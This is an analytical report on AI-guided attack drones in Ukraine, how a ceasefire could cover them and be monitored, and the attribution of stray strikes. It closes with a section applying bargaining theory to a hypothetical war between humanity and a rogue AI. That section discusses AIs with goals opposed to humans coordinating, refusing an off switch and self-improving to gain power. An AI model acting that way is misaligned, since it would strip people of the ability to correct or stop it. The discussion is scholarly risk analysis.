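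Near its destination, the drone starts looking for targets. Engineers have trained its software on many labelled pictures of objects such as tanks, trains or warehouses. Such software typically marks anything in the camera image that resembles one of these objects and scores the match. If the score is high enough, the drone locks on to the object and steers to keep it in the centre of the picture until impact. Beskrestnov gives the example of a drone that follows a railway line until it finds a train and then attacks the locomotive. Another might recognise a warehouse by its shape and the lorries parked outside.

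Even rare mistakes add up over a flight. Suppose the software checks ten images a second for two minutes and wrongly reports a target in one image in a thousand. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,200 images is about 70%. Engineers can remove most random errors by requiring the same match in several images in a row, but this does not help if a water tank looks like a propane tank in every image.

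People in Zaporizhzhia are trying to exploit the same weakness. They have put up plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks so that the software will not recognise the tanks, according to Rzeczpospolita, and have hung nets over hundreds of kilometres of road. These defences would keep working during a ceasefire and do not depend on Russian cooperation.

Both armies already widely use a more limited system called last-stage guidance. An operator watches live video, finds a target and marks it. The software then steers the drone for the final seconds, even if jamming cuts the radio link. In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry tested whether drones could lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls.

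At 100 km/h, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. Until then, the operator can choose not to attack. A Molniya without a link cannot be recalled after takeoff, so on a 60 km flight at the same speed, it is beyond recall for 36 minutes.

### Why jamming leads to weapons that nobody can recall

Russia and Ukraine jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target. Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones like Hezbollah's in large numbers. In 2025 it also began linking drones so that they could relay one another's signals, and it relied on this more after February 2026, when SpaceX cut off the Starlink satellite terminals that Russian troops were using without permission. Ukraine has put more effort into onboard AI.

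The cable and the relays both keep a pilot in control, but the cable limits the drone's range, and an enemy can still detect or jam the relays. A drone that needs no link avoids both problems and does not reveal where its crew is.

Armies also have a financial reason to use last-stage guidance. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module for it from $150. The company says the module adds 10% to 20% to the cost of a drone and makes it two to five times as likely to hit. Even if the module added 20% to the cost and only doubled the number of hits, each hit would cost 40% less. These are the seller's figures, but the true improvement could be much smaller and still pay for the module.

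Jamming explains why armies give up live video better than it explains why they give up the ability to recall a drone. Video needs a continuous, high-capacity signal. An order to stop is only a few bytes long, so a transmitter can repeat it many times and spread it over many frequencies, which makes it much harder to jam. A drone can also listen for this order without transmitting, so carrying a receiver would not give away the drone's position.

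An army might fear that the enemy would copy the stop code from a captured drone, as Ukrainians copied the data in the Molniya's computer. A digital signature would largely solve this problem, because the drone would carry only the key for checking orders, and the army would keep the separate key for creating them. Russia could probably have built this into the Molniya, but its engineers may have seen little point in being able to recall a weapon that flies for half an hour.

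Jamming would also cause trouble on the day of a ceasefire. For Russia to recall drones already in the air, Ukraine might have to switch off the jammers blocking the recall order. That would expose Ukrainian troops to any Russian pilots who kept attacking.

### How long each weapon could break a truce

The table compares how long different weapons stay dangerous after an army launches or lays them, and who can stop them. The durations are rough estimates, apart from the Molniya's range, the two-hour search that General Chauhan described for the Harop, and the treaty standard for scattered mines.

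| Weapon | Endurance | Communication link | Means of disabling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molniya without an antenna | Up to about 40 minutes | None | Nets, decoys or gunfire; otherwise it soon runs out of power |
| Radio-controlled attack drone | Usually under an hour | Radio, unless the enemy jams it | The pilot breaks off the attack |
| Fibre-optic attack drone | Usually under an hour | Cable | The pilot breaks off the attack |
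| Harop loitering munition | About two hours of searching | Data link | The operator calls off the attack |
| Long-range one-way drone | Several hours | Often none | Air defences |
| Landed drone waiting beside a road | Hours to days, or longer with a solar panel | Cable, radio or none | A stop order if it has a link; otherwise a timer, a flat battery or a search team |
| Scattered land mine that meets the treaty standard | Up to 30 days for at least 90% of mines; 120 days for nearly all | None | Self-destruction, a back-up that disables the mine, or clearance |
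| Sea mine without a timer | Years | None | Sweeping or hunting |
| Long-endurance sea vehicle | Months | Satellite at the surface, little or none when submerged | A stop order when it next surfaces, a timer, or a hunt by the enemy's navy |

The drones used at Zaporizhzhia are among the easiest of these weapons to include in a ceasefire. As with the Harop, crews would only need to stop launching early, in this case an hour before the ceasefire begins. Only the crews need to receive the order, and they are on the ground with telephones. A timer that starts at launch would add a second safeguard.

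A landed drone is harder to deal with. Suppose it has a 200 watt-hour battery and keeps half the charge for flying. A computer that analyses video continuously might use 10 watts, which would drain the other half in 10 hours. If the drone switched the computer off and ran only a half-watt vibration sensor, it could wait for 200 hours, or just over eight days. A passing lorry would then wake the computer, which would decide whether to attack. An army with such drones would have to stop placing them more than a week before a ceasefire, or go back and collect them.

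Endurance also affects how many weapons are still active when a ceasefire begins. The average number is the rate at which an army launches or lays them multiplied by how long each one lasts. If Russia launched 48 Molniyas a day, or two an hour, and each flew for 36 minutes, an average of 1.2 would be in the air at any moment. If it landed 48 drones a day and each waited for eight days, 384 would be active. If it laid 48 mines a day and each lasted 120 days, there would be 5,760. These averages are upper limits, because some weapons will find a target or fail early. Russia launches its Molniyas in waves, so when a ceasefire begins there could be none in the air or a whole group.

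Sea vehicles can last longer than any other uncrewed craft in the table, but they may be easier to stop than a landed drone without a receiver. A vehicle that surfaces once a day to use its satellite link could receive the order to stop within 24 hours. If it stays submerged for a month to avoid detection, its government cannot be sure of stopping it before it surfaces, and may not know where it is. A shut-off timer that runs from its last radio contact would limit the danger.

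A drone without a link also cannot send back information about what it has hit. Beskrestnov says Russian social media channels have offered money for videos of Shahed strikes, and he thinks Russia wants them to check how well the drones' visual navigation works. If he is right, the Russian military relies partly on bystanders' videos to learn where some of its drones hit. After a strike in the first hour of a truce, it might not know whether one of them was responsible, which would make it even harder for monitors to judge who had ordered the attack.

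### How common these weapons are

On 29 October 2026, Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that dozens of Molniyas with this technology were attacking around Zaporizhzhia every day. He also said that the V2U, the Lancet and some versions of the Geran, Russia's name for the Shahed, use AI to navigate or search for targets, and that one drone launched from Crimea had found and attacked a Ukrainian port by itself. Ukrainian intelligence has reported finding Jetson modules in the V2U, in a version of the Shahed and in the S-71M cruise missile.

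Optical navigation alone does not make a weapon autonomous in the sense used here, and Beskrestnov did not say how many of the daily attacks involved software that selected a target. In July he described large-scale use in Zaporizhzhia but also said that autonomous target selection was still in the early stages of combat testing on both sides, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. He may have been describing many flights of an experimental weapon. He was also open about wanting to alert the public.

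Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. The claim as reported includes no starting number, so it doesn't show how many strikes there were. The ministry also says that a human decides whether to use the technology, which suggests that most of these strikes used last-stage guidance.

But Ukraine is also testing weapons that select their own targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukrainian forces had tried them on fuel depots and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea, and that the tests had killed no civilians. The Straits Times' *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion article, describes reported strikes by fully autonomous Hornet drones on the supply routes to Crimea in June. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026)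 reports that soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade have said their Bumblebee drones can work with or without a pilot. The same drone could therefore count as remotely controlled on one flight and autonomous on another.

The share of each side's drones that choose their own targets is probably still small, but neither government has published a figure. Meduza writes that, until now, the two armies have used machine vision at scale only after an operator has chosen the target.

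The drone attacks on civilians in Kherson show that much of the killing still depends on pilots. On 4 August 2026, a Russian drone chased a vegetable seller called Yuriy through a market in the city. He held up a handful of garlic to its camera to show the operator that he was a civilian, but the drone exploded anyway and wounded him. A police spokesman said such attacks had happened daily for two years. Slugger O'Toole's *Why a treaty on ‘killer robots’ would not stop ‘human safaris’…* (2026) uses the case to argue that a treaty requiring human control would not have protected him, since a human was in control throughout.

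The same fact is more encouraging for a ceasefire. The pilots who attack Kherson, like Hezbollah's, fly by live video, so their commanders can order them to stop. If they carried on after such an order, the problem would be indiscipline or bad faith.

This could change quickly, because small teams can write the software. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Russian freelancers had used Claude to write code for a swarm of drones that would choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. According to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026), the group also did civilian work and claimed to have state funding, which Anthropic could not verify. The report does not link the group to the Zaporizhzhia strike or show that its drones ever flew in combat. The group's design included software for returning to base, so even these developers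 had planned for a drone that could end its mission without attacking.

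## A ceasefire in Ukraine that covers drones

Russia could stop drones like the one that struck Zaporizhzhia by ordering its crews not to launch any more, but it would first have to agree to a ceasefire with Ukraine. The two countries have tried several truces since 2014, and nearly all broke down or never took hold.

### Monitoring under the Minsk agreements

The Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015 aimed to end the fighting between Ukraine and Russian-backed forces in the eastern region of Donbas. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), to which both countries belong, sent civilian monitors who watched the front with patrols, cameras and drones. In *Enabling Peace*, Kemp (2026) draws on that mission's experience to plan how to monitor a future ceasefire. He wrote the plan for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a foundation that the Swiss government supports.

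The monitors recorded many violations, but their reports had little effect. Because the published lists didn't say who was responsible, each side could quote the entries that embarrassed the other or question the monitors' objectivity. Kemp cites Alexander Hug, a former deputy head of the mission, who concluded that more information doesn't automatically improve compliance. The parties must also have agreed how to establish blame and what happens next. A joint commission on the ceasefire operated only from 2014 to 2017, according to GCSP (2026), another paper from the Geneva Centre.

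Fighters also shot at the mission's cameras and drones and interfered with its flights. An army may expect fewer consequences for destroying a camera than for turning back a patrol, and it can use the attack to test how the monitors react. The equipment caused suspicion too, because a drone that records ceasefire violations also records where the trenches are.

This explains fairly well why monitoring did not restrain the troops along the line, but it explains much less about Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Russia's leaders ordered that invasion, and better cameras in Donbas would hardly have prevented it.

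### The truces of 2025 and 2026

During 2025, Ukraine repeatedly accepted White House ceasefire proposals, while Russia refused to halt its invasion (York, 2025, *End to war 'depends on Russia's commitment to peace,' Ukraine, US agree*). When Ukraine proposed a Christmas truce that December, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said Russia did not want to give Ukraine "a breathing space" to prepare for more war (The Telegraph India, *Christmas truce hinges on peace deal as US-led Ukraine talks gather pace*).

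A few weeks later, Ukraine made the same complaint about Russia. President Volodymyr Zelensky said Russia had used a short US-backed truce on energy attacks to stockpile weapons before firing a record number of ballistic missiles, according to Meta.mk's *Преговорите меѓу Русија и Украина во Абу Даби се продуктивни* (2026).

Another truce followed in May 2026. Magyar Nemzet's *Orosz–ukrán háborús összefoglaló* (2026) cites a communiqué with a count of 6,300 drone attacks during the truce, more than any other kind of attack. This total can't show which attacks a government ordered, which came from crews that had not received the order to stop, and which were replies to an attack by the other side.

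The most successful truce covered a small part of the front, the Russian-occupied town of Oleshky on the Dnipro River. Its population had fallen from about 24,000 to about 2,000, and former residents said some of those left were hunting pigeons for food (The Straits Times' *Ukraine, Russia say US-brokered truce holding in ravaged city of Oleshky*). Russia and Ukraine agreed to hold their fire there from 27 October to 1 November 2026 so that aid could get in and civilians could leave. After 30 hours, the human rights commissioners of both countries reported no violations (Los Angeles Times' *A ceasefire in a Ukrainian city is holding, officials say*, 2026).

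They still reported none at the end, by which time close to 800 people had left. But the next morning, Ukraine's General Staff said that Russia had used the six days to rotate units, fortify positions, bring up ammunition and extend its anti-drone nets. Boserup points out in *Two Monitors Watched Oleshky for Six Days and Found Nothing Wrong* that both statements could be true, because the agreement prohibited firing but did not clearly say whether troops could move, dig or resupply. Each side had made one person responsible for checking compliance.

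Davyd Arakhamia, a Ukrainian negotiator, later admitted that at the start "we actually forgot to implement a mechanism for monitoring incidents". Both sides soon cited intelligence reports of troop movements and ammunition deliveries. The negotiators then allowed each side to keep two observation drones in the air and use the footage as evidence (UA.News' *In Oleshky, during the ceasefire, the parties were allowed to spy*). Arakhamia, who had reason to defend a truce he had helped to negotiate, thought that any regrouping had been minor. A Ukrainian brigade commander, who had reason to stress the danger he faced, said that Russia had moved more than 1,000 personnel across the river.

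Oleshky was quiet, but drone attacks continued elsewhere. On the last night of the truce, Russia launched 433 drones at other parts of Ukraine, and a Russian governor reported that air defences had shot down more than 100 Ukrainian drones over his region (National Herald's *Kherson residents brace for renewed fighting as localised Ukraine ceasefire ends*).

### Where the talks stood in December 2026

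In early December 2026, Russia and Ukraine had no general ceasefire and no date for their next meeting. Their negotiators had met American officials in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, for the first time since February. In earlier rounds they had sought terms for a ceasefire, but Russia kept insisting that Ukrainian troops leave Donbas, according to LB.ua. In November they mainly discussed security guarantees and reconstruction.

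On 12 November, President Vladimir Putin told the American envoys, in a televised exchange, that he would not accept "grey", or demilitarised, zones between the two armies and wanted a single line, the state border as Russia defines it. He also called any foreign troops in Ukraine a "legitimate target". But he offered a temporary local truce in Kostyantynivka, a front-line city where he said 400 to 500 civilians remained, according to Daily Sabah's *Putin holds firm on Ukraine demands, offers brief cease-fire* (2026).

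American envoys sounded more optimistic in public than the evidence justified. On 19 November, Jared Kushner said the United States had probably persuaded Russia to accept security guarantees for Ukraine modelled on Article 5, NATO's mutual defence clause. The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, called such guarantees unacceptable (Inshe TV's *Кушнер і Віткофф зустрілися з безпековиками Британії, Франції та Німеччини* (2026)). After a closed Senate briefing on 1 December, Senator Chris Coons said he had the impression that the envoys "don't have a plan". The Wall Street Journal also reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said Russia was not serious about negotiating, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*.

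Neither side had broken off contact. In late November, Ryabkov said he had no doubt there would be another round of talks, and Zelensky's chief of staff, Kyrylo Budanov, hoped for one before Christmas (Report, *Ukraine, Russia, US and Europe could hold talks before Christmas*, 2026).

Officers from the Ukrainian, Russian and American militaries had made more progress than the politicians and had already written a long document on how to monitor a ceasefire. Arakhamia said the humanitarian mission in Oleshky had been too urgent to test the document fully, and he wanted to try it on the next one (UNN's *Ukraine, the US and Russia have developed a ceasefire mechanism*). The two armies may therefore be able to agree on procedures before their governments agree on where the line should run.

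### Which flights to ban

*Integrating Uncrewed Aerial Systems into Ceasefire Agreements* (Khotcholava, 2026), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, identifies the challenges drones pose for ceasefires and offers options for mediators, negotiators and monitors. Kemp's plan applies to Ukraine in particular.

Kemp's ideal rule would keep both sides' drones out of a buffer zone between the armies. A weaker rule would forbid flights below an agreed altitude, such as 3,000 metres. Either rule is easier to enforce than a ban on only armed or autonomous drones. A monitor on the ground often can't tell whether a small drone carries explosives, let alone how it selects targets. If the agreement bans every unregistered drone, the monitor only has to show that one was there.

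A second rule would have to cover attack drones wherever they are launched from. Russia could respect the buffer zone and still send hundreds of long-range drones around or over it to Kyiv, as it did while Oleshky was quiet.

The monitors would need drones themselves. Kemp suggests giving them distinctive colours, radio transponders and a few reserved radio channels. He also relays a proposal for each authorised drone to transmit a rapidly changing digital signature that everyone could check against a shared, tamper-resistant record. This would make it hard to impersonate a monitor's drone, but something else would have to detect a drone that transmits nothing before anyone noticed that its signature was missing.

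Oleshky suggests a cheaper arrangement, in which each side flies a small number of observation drones. But each side would own its footage and could release only what suits it. The drones could also map targets for when the truce ends. Fixed routes and a live feed to both sides would reduce the selective release of footage but not the mapping of targets.

### How far apart to keep the forces

Kemp expects a buffer zone about 15 km wide along a front of more than 1,000 km. Monitors would have to watch about 15,000 square kilometres, plus the areas behind the zone. A drone flying at 100 km/h would cross the zone in nine minutes.

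The zone would therefore give some warning but little protection. A Russian crew at the edge of the zone could use a Molniya with a range of 60 km to strike up to 45 km beyond the other side. A zone wide enough to stop such drones by distance alone would include entire cities.

Distance rules work better for heavy weapons than for drones. Inspectors can find artillery and missile launchers, and Kemp proposes locking withdrawn weapons inside a perimeter with sensors that detect anything moving in or out. A crew can hide a plywood and foam drone in a barn and drive it to the front in a van. Limits on drone crews would help monitors recognise a violation when they found one, but monitors would be unlikely to find every violation.

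Kemp also wants both armies to move their air defences and jammers far enough back that they cannot threaten aircraft over the zone. This would protect the monitors but leave nearby towns more exposed to any drone that broke the ban. Ukraine might reasonably refuse unless it could keep nets and short-range guns around those towns, with inspectors free to check them.

### What to tell the units

The order to stop would have to come earlier for weapons that stay active longer. If fighting is to end at noon on Sunday, crews might have to launch their last long-range drones on Saturday night, and the order to stop using landed drones would have to go out the week before.

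Each brigade could then confirm in writing to a joint centre that it had received the order. This wouldn't prevent disobedience, but if a brigade acknowledged the order on Saturday and launched a drone strike on Monday, its government would find it harder to claim that the order had never arrived.

The order also has to cover everything the agreement covers. Kemp advises negotiators to be precise on technical matters, because in a ceasefire "ambiguity kills". The terms for Oleshky should have said whether each side could relieve tired soldiers, repair trenches or bring up ammunition. An agreement that lets an army replace 500 soldiers with another 500 may be easier to keep than one that forbids all movement, since the soldiers in the trenches will eventually need relief. But monitors would then have to count the soldiers arriving and leaving.

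Negotiators must also decide what to do about cyberattacks. Kemp would probably keep detailed cyber rules in a separate agreement, because cyberattacks are easy to launch and hard to attribute. But he notes that leaving the subject out entirely would create doubt about what the ceasefire permits. A short clause could at least ban attacks on the monitors' data and on the systems that carry orders to stop.

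### Declaring the weapons already in place

The humanitarian convoy for Oleshky could not enter until deminers had cleared the road. In a general ceasefire, both mines and landed drones would have to be cleared along the entire front.

Each side could declare the dormant weapons it had left in the zone, giving the kind of details that Amended Protocol II requires for scattered mines. It could then collect them, disable them remotely, or let them expire while everyone stayed away. Kemp suggests using uncrewed ground vehicles with cameras to find mines, and markers with lights and cameras to show where the withdrawal line runs.

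Neither army would want to hand over such a list, since it would reveal how they lay ambushes. Both will also have lost track of some weapons. The agreement could give them a reason to declare honestly. If a declared weapon went off before its shut-off time, the joint commission would treat it as an accident, provided its owner had given the right location. An undeclared weapon would count as a violation whatever the cause. A commander unsure whether an old drone still worked would then do better to report it.

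### Watching 1,000 km of front

No single sensor can cover such a long and varied line. Kemp cites RAND's view that a combination of sensors could provide persistent coverage, and he recommends several layers. Satellites and long-range drones would cover the areas well behind the front. Radar, cameras on masts or tethered balloons, and sound and vibration sensors would monitor the zone itself. Patrols could carry small quadcopters with a range of about 5 km.

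The layers have to work together, as some rough arithmetic shows. The long-range drones that Kemp describes can stay up for 20 hours or more and have a range of at least 200 km. If each patrolled 200 km of the front, five would have to be in the air at all times, which would take at least six aircraft in rotation, plus spares. But a drone flying back and forth along its stretch at 150 km/h would return to each end only every 2 hours and 40 minutes. A Molniya could cross the zone many times in that interval. Fixed cameras would close such gaps, but a single row would take 200 masts if each mast could watch 5 km.

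Vibration sensors could fill some of the remaining gaps. Scientists already use networks of them, together with instruments that pick up very low-frequency sound, to detect nuclear tests. In Ukraine, such networks could detect explosions across the whole conflict zone, including at night and in places that no camera covers. They would show when and where something exploded. To learn who fired it, investigators would need to combine these data with recordings from nearby sound sensors, radar tracks or wreckage.

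Radio receivers along the edge of the zone could detect a pilot's control signal or a drone's video, and monitors might be allowed to jam these signals. The receivers would miss drones on a fibre-optic cable and drones with no radio link to their operators, so the network should not depend mainly on radio.

To monitor the sea, Kemp suggests coastal radar, which commonly reaches 180 to 200 km, and buoys with cameras or sound sensors. Uncrewed boats could also patrol, but Ukraine has used them to attack ships, so any unfamiliar one might alarm both navies.

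UN missions have used parts of this system before. Peacekeepers in Cyprus have watched their buffer zone with cameras and motion sensors, and the mission in Mali used radar, tethered balloons and drones, according to ZIF, a German centre for peace operations. Neither mission faced armies as experienced at jamming and shooting down drones as Russia's and Ukraine's. Kemp would treat any attack on the monitors' equipment as a violation in itself, so that fighters could no longer attack it with little consequence, as they could under Minsk.

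People would still have to operate the sensors, talk to residents and visit the sites. Philenews' *Νέος γύρος επαφών Ουκρανίας–Ρωσίας στο Άμπου Ντάμπι* (2026) reports that European governments proposed a limited force early in 2026, and that the United States offered satellite data, intelligence and drone flights but no ground troops. Russia rejects European soldiers and may distrust data that comes only from the United States. Kemp suggests a trade in which a side that objects to intrusive technology accepts more human monitors, and vice versa. Civilian monitors from countries outside the war, with their own sensors, look like the most plausible compromise, though Putin has not said he would accept them.

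### Investigating a strike together

Kemp distinguishes monitoring (observing and gathering information) from verification (assessing whether a party has complied with a particular term). Sensors do most of the monitoring, but verification needs a procedure that both sides have accepted.

The parties would first decide which incidents to investigate, since they could not examine every burst of rifle fire. For serious incidents, the joint centre could send a drone at once, followed by a team with one member from each side and one from a third party. Wahidullah Noorzai, a writer on field strategy whom Boserup quotes, would require a preliminary assessment within six hours and a formal finding within 24 where the evidence allows. A slow finding is of limited use because commanders may already have decided for themselves whom to blame.

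To investigate a drone strike, the team would want the wreckage, the radar track and the crew's launch records. The drone's computer may also hold evidence, as the Molniya's did. The side that launched the drone will not want an enemy officer to read its code, so a third party could examine it and report only what is relevant to the strike. The investigators would also need to protect their evidence, and Kemp recommends digital watermarks on images and a record of everyone who has handled each file, because either side might alter data to hide its own violations or discredit the other.

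The two sides may disagree about what the evidence means, even when it is good. PILPG's *Ukraine Drafting Notes* warns that disagreements about monitoring reports, or accusations of bias, could undermine confidence in the ceasefire. Kemp therefore favours third-party help with the analysis, perhaps at a centre in another country. The centre in Istanbul that supervised Ukraine's grain exports is one precedent. Russia, Ukraine, Türkiye and the UN had representatives there.

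### Was the strike deliberate?

A single disputed drone attack may be enough to derail negotiations. Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, claimed in November 2026 that Russia, Ukraine and the United States had agreed on a demilitarised zone, and that an alleged drone attack on Putin's residence on 29 December 2025 had destroyed the deal (Soha's *Tổng thống Ukraine đã phá vỡ một thỏa thuận "béo bở* (2026)). His story is doubtful, because he is Putin's ally and the same article shows that the parties were still far apart on Donbas that month. But it shows how a government can use an attack that the parties have not jointly investigated to explain why it abandoned a deal.

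When a strike breaks a ceasefire, the chance that the enemy's government ordered it depends heavily on how reliable the weapons are. Suppose that on any day of the ceasefire, there is a 1% chance that the government orders an attack. On 4% of the other days, a fault or an officer acting without orders causes a strike. The chance of a strike on a given day is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04, or 4.96%. Orders account for only 1 percentage point of that, so when a strike occurs, the chance that the government ordered it is 1 ÷ 4.96, or about 20%.

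If better engineering and discipline cut the accident rate from 4% to 0.5%, the probability that the same strike is deliberate rises to about 67%, even though the enemy's intentions haven't changed. The table also shows the probability of 30 days without an accidental strike if the enemy orders no strikes.

| Chance of an accidental strike per day | Chance that a strike was deliberate | Chance of 30 days without an accidental strike |
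|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20% | 29% |
| 2% | 34% | 55% |
| 1% | 50% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 86% |

All the percentages are invented, but the pattern holds for other values. Unreliable weapons break a ceasefire more often, and they make it easier for a government that wants to cheat to pass off deliberate attacks as malfunctions.

Accidental strikes can hide many deliberate ones. Suppose the victim retaliates only when a strike is more likely than not to be deliberate. If the chance of an accidental strike is 4% a day, the enemy could order an attack about once every 26 days before reaching that threshold. If the chance is 0.5%, the enemy could do so only about once every 200 days. A government planning to cheat therefore has a reason to leave its drones unreliable and its local commanders loosely supervised.

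A good investigation can partly make up for unreliable weapons. Suppose investigators look for a sign of intent, such as a target file that headquarters loaded on the day of the strike, and would find it after 80% of deliberate strikes but only 10% of accidental ones. Finding it multiplies the odds that the attack was deliberate by eight. With the 4% accident rate, the probability of a deliberate attack rises from 20% to about 67%, the same as after cutting the accident rate to 0.5%. If investigators look and don't find it, the probability falls to about 5%, and an innocent government can show that result to the other side as evidence.

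Patterns over time also help. If accidents alone cause strikes on 4% of days, independently of one another, the chance of strikes on four or more days in a month is only about 3%, so four such days would be good grounds for suspicion. But accidents may not be independent, because one bad software update could make dozens of drones fail in the same week.

### Responding without restarting the war

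Under Article 40 of the 1907 Hague Regulations on land warfare, one side can denounce an armistice after a serious violation by the other. Boserup notes that the rules don't specify who confirms the violation or how quickly. They also provide few responses between tolerating the violation and ending the armistice, so a modern agreement would need to add milder ones.

After a first unexplained strike, the side that owned the drone might have to compensate the victims and ground that model until it had explained the failure. Noorzai would require a side that advanced during the truce to restore the agreed position within a fixed time. Penalties for repeated strikes could include wider inspections, the loss of permitted flights or a suspension of sanctions relief. Boserup would also have the agreement state Ukraine's right to resume fire after a confirmed breach. Noorzai's rule that suspicion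 alone never justifies shooting back should apply at every step, except when troops have to shoot down a drone that is about to hit them.

The milder penalties should not depend on proof of intent. If a government must ground its drones after any strike, whether it ordered the strike or not, it gains much less by pretending that an attack was an accident, and it has a reason to fix faults and discipline reckless officers. The drawback is that an honest government is punished for real accidents, which is easier to accept if the penalties are small and apply equally to both sides. Investigators would still have to rule out a staged attack, because a government could fly a captured enemy drone into its own territory to trigger a penalty against the other side.

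### If one side means to resume the war

Peskov's remark about a "breathing space" and Ukraine's complaints after Oleshky reflect the same fear, that the enemy will use a ceasefire to prepare its next offensive. Cameras don't remove that intention, and a government that expects to win more by fighting can comply with every rule until it attacks.

Monitoring can still change whether the attack is worth making. In Fearon's model, suppose a ceasefire leaves Russia with 0.55 of what is in dispute, and its losses from a new war would equal 0.1. If a surprise attack would give it a 0.7 chance of winning everything, war is worth 0.6, so Russia attacks. If sensors gave Ukraine enough warning to lower that chance to 0.6, war would be worth only 0.5, and Russia would do better to keep the ceasefire. But if Russia had a 0.7 chance even without surprise, the sensors would make no difference. Monitoring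 therefore protects Ukraine only if Ukraine also has forces ready to act on the warning.

A large offensive is easier to detect in advance than a single drone attack, because fuel, ammunition, bridging equipment and thousands of soldiers have to move first. In Oleshky, Ukraine detected Russian movements, or at least claimed to, but the agreement did not provide for a response. If the agreement had included a written limit on troop numbers, the same movements would have been a violation before anyone fired.

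Some monitoring arrangements could help a government that plans to attack by showing it where the other side's positions are. It would also benefit if the other side had moved its air defences back from the front. Negotiators should therefore leave the steps that are hardest to reverse until the more easily reversed ones have worked for some months. An army can resume observation flights in an hour, but it may need days to return air defences to the front and much longer to lay a minefield again.

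A local truce in Kostyantynivka could test whether the two armies can share footage, pass on orders and investigate a stray drone within a day. It would be weak evidence of whether Russia or Ukraine would keep a longer ceasefire, because neither side would give up much by pausing the fighting in one city for five days.

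## Making peace with an adversary that is itself an AI

The plans for a ceasefire in Ukraine assume that both governments can order their forces to stop, answer for a violation and accept a penalty. An AI fighting on its own behalf would have no government to do these things.

### Three kinds of adversary

A state with autonomous weapons can make a ceasefire like any other state. Nobody could recall the Molniya drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, but Russia's government could have told its crews not to launch any more.

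A state may also delegate decisions to AI, as China did in RAND's wargame. Its government can sign a ceasefire, but the promise is reliable only if officials can and will overrule the software. The other side has to judge whether officials or the software control the decisions. Even so, it can negotiate with human leaders, and other governments can put pressure on them.

A peace agreement lacks a human signatory only when the adversary is an AI that acts for no state and that no company or armed group controls. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that if AI remains a tool, the other party to the bargain is whoever controls it. An AI without a controller might be a single system, many copies of one system, or different systems working together. Outsiders could find it hard to tell whether an AI is acting independently, because a government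 could secretly shelter a rogue AI or falsely claim that its own had gone rogue.

### Goldstein's argument

In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, Totschnig (2023) complained that writers on AI risk had overlooked the danger that an advanced AI might come to see humans as a threat to its existence and attack them deliberately. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applies Fearon's bargaining model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human capabilities, to examine whether such a conflict would lead to war or to a bargain.

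He assumes that these systems have goals that conflict with those of humans, can anticipate what others will do and plan around it, and are roughly as powerful as humans. The last assumption rules out much weaker AIs, which would pose little threat, and vastly stronger ones, which would have no reason to bargain with humans.

The AIs must also be able to act together. Goldstein suggests they could pool money through digital banking, settle disputes with online polls and eventually pay for their own police. They might also fight as rebels inside a weak state, without a government of their own.

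The assumption about power limits the argument more than the other two do. Goldstein expects AI capabilities to grow quickly, so an AI might spend only a short time in the range where bargaining makes sense. No existing AI is as powerful as those he describes.

Within that range, as in any war in Fearon's model, there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Goldstein argues that the two sides would be unusually likely to fail to reach it.

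### Misjudging the odds

The strength and likely behaviour of an AI adversary would be harder to judge than those of another state. States can count one another's tanks and have often fought each other before. Nobody has fought a war against AI, and scores on multiple-choice tests are little help in predicting who would win one. Weapons would also affect the two sides differently, since biological weapons can kill people but would not harm a data centre. Developers have little insight into how trained models reach their decisions, and the models can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar settings.

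Uncertainty alone does not cause a war. Suppose war would destroy 20% of what is at stake and each side puts its own chance of winning at 50%. Each side then expects to get 40% by fighting, so it will accept any deal that gives it more, however weak the evidence behind its estimate. A deal becomes impossible only if the two estimates add up to more than 125%, for example if the humans put their chance at 90% and the AI puts its own at 50%.

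Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such a gap. AI systems may analyse evidence differently from people, and either side may bluff. People may also assume that machines could never fight back, and so treat victory as certain. They could plausibly make this last mistake before a war, but would probably abandon the assumption after their first serious defeat.

### When one side is growing stronger

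The commitment problem may be harder to solve with an AI than with a state. Goldstein expects AI to gain power faster than any state has. Models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power, some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, and AI may increasingly help to improve itself. These trends don't measure military strength, so the size of the shift in power is a guess.

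A simple example shows why the size of the shift in power matters. Humans and an AI divide resources worth 1 in each of two years, and a war in the first year would settle the division for both. War destroys 20% of the resources, and humans' chance of winning falls from 90% in the first year to 10% in the second. If humans fight in the first year, they can expect 0.72 a year, or 1.44 in total. If they wait, the AI can offer them everything in the first year, but it will concede at most 0.28 in the second because it could expect 0.72 from a war. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.28 to humans, which is less than they expect from fighting, so they attack in the first year.

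If humans' chance of winning fell only to 70%, they could count on at least 0.56 of the resources in the second year, so giving them 0.88 in the first year would be enough to keep the peace. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon, which found that rational sides can often avoid war by bargaining when power shifts gradually, while sudden jumps in capability are more dangerous.

Some compromises would shift power. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker in every later dispute, and humans become the weaker side if they let the AI improve itself. A ceasefire that included either step would require one party to disarm first.

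### No front line to freeze

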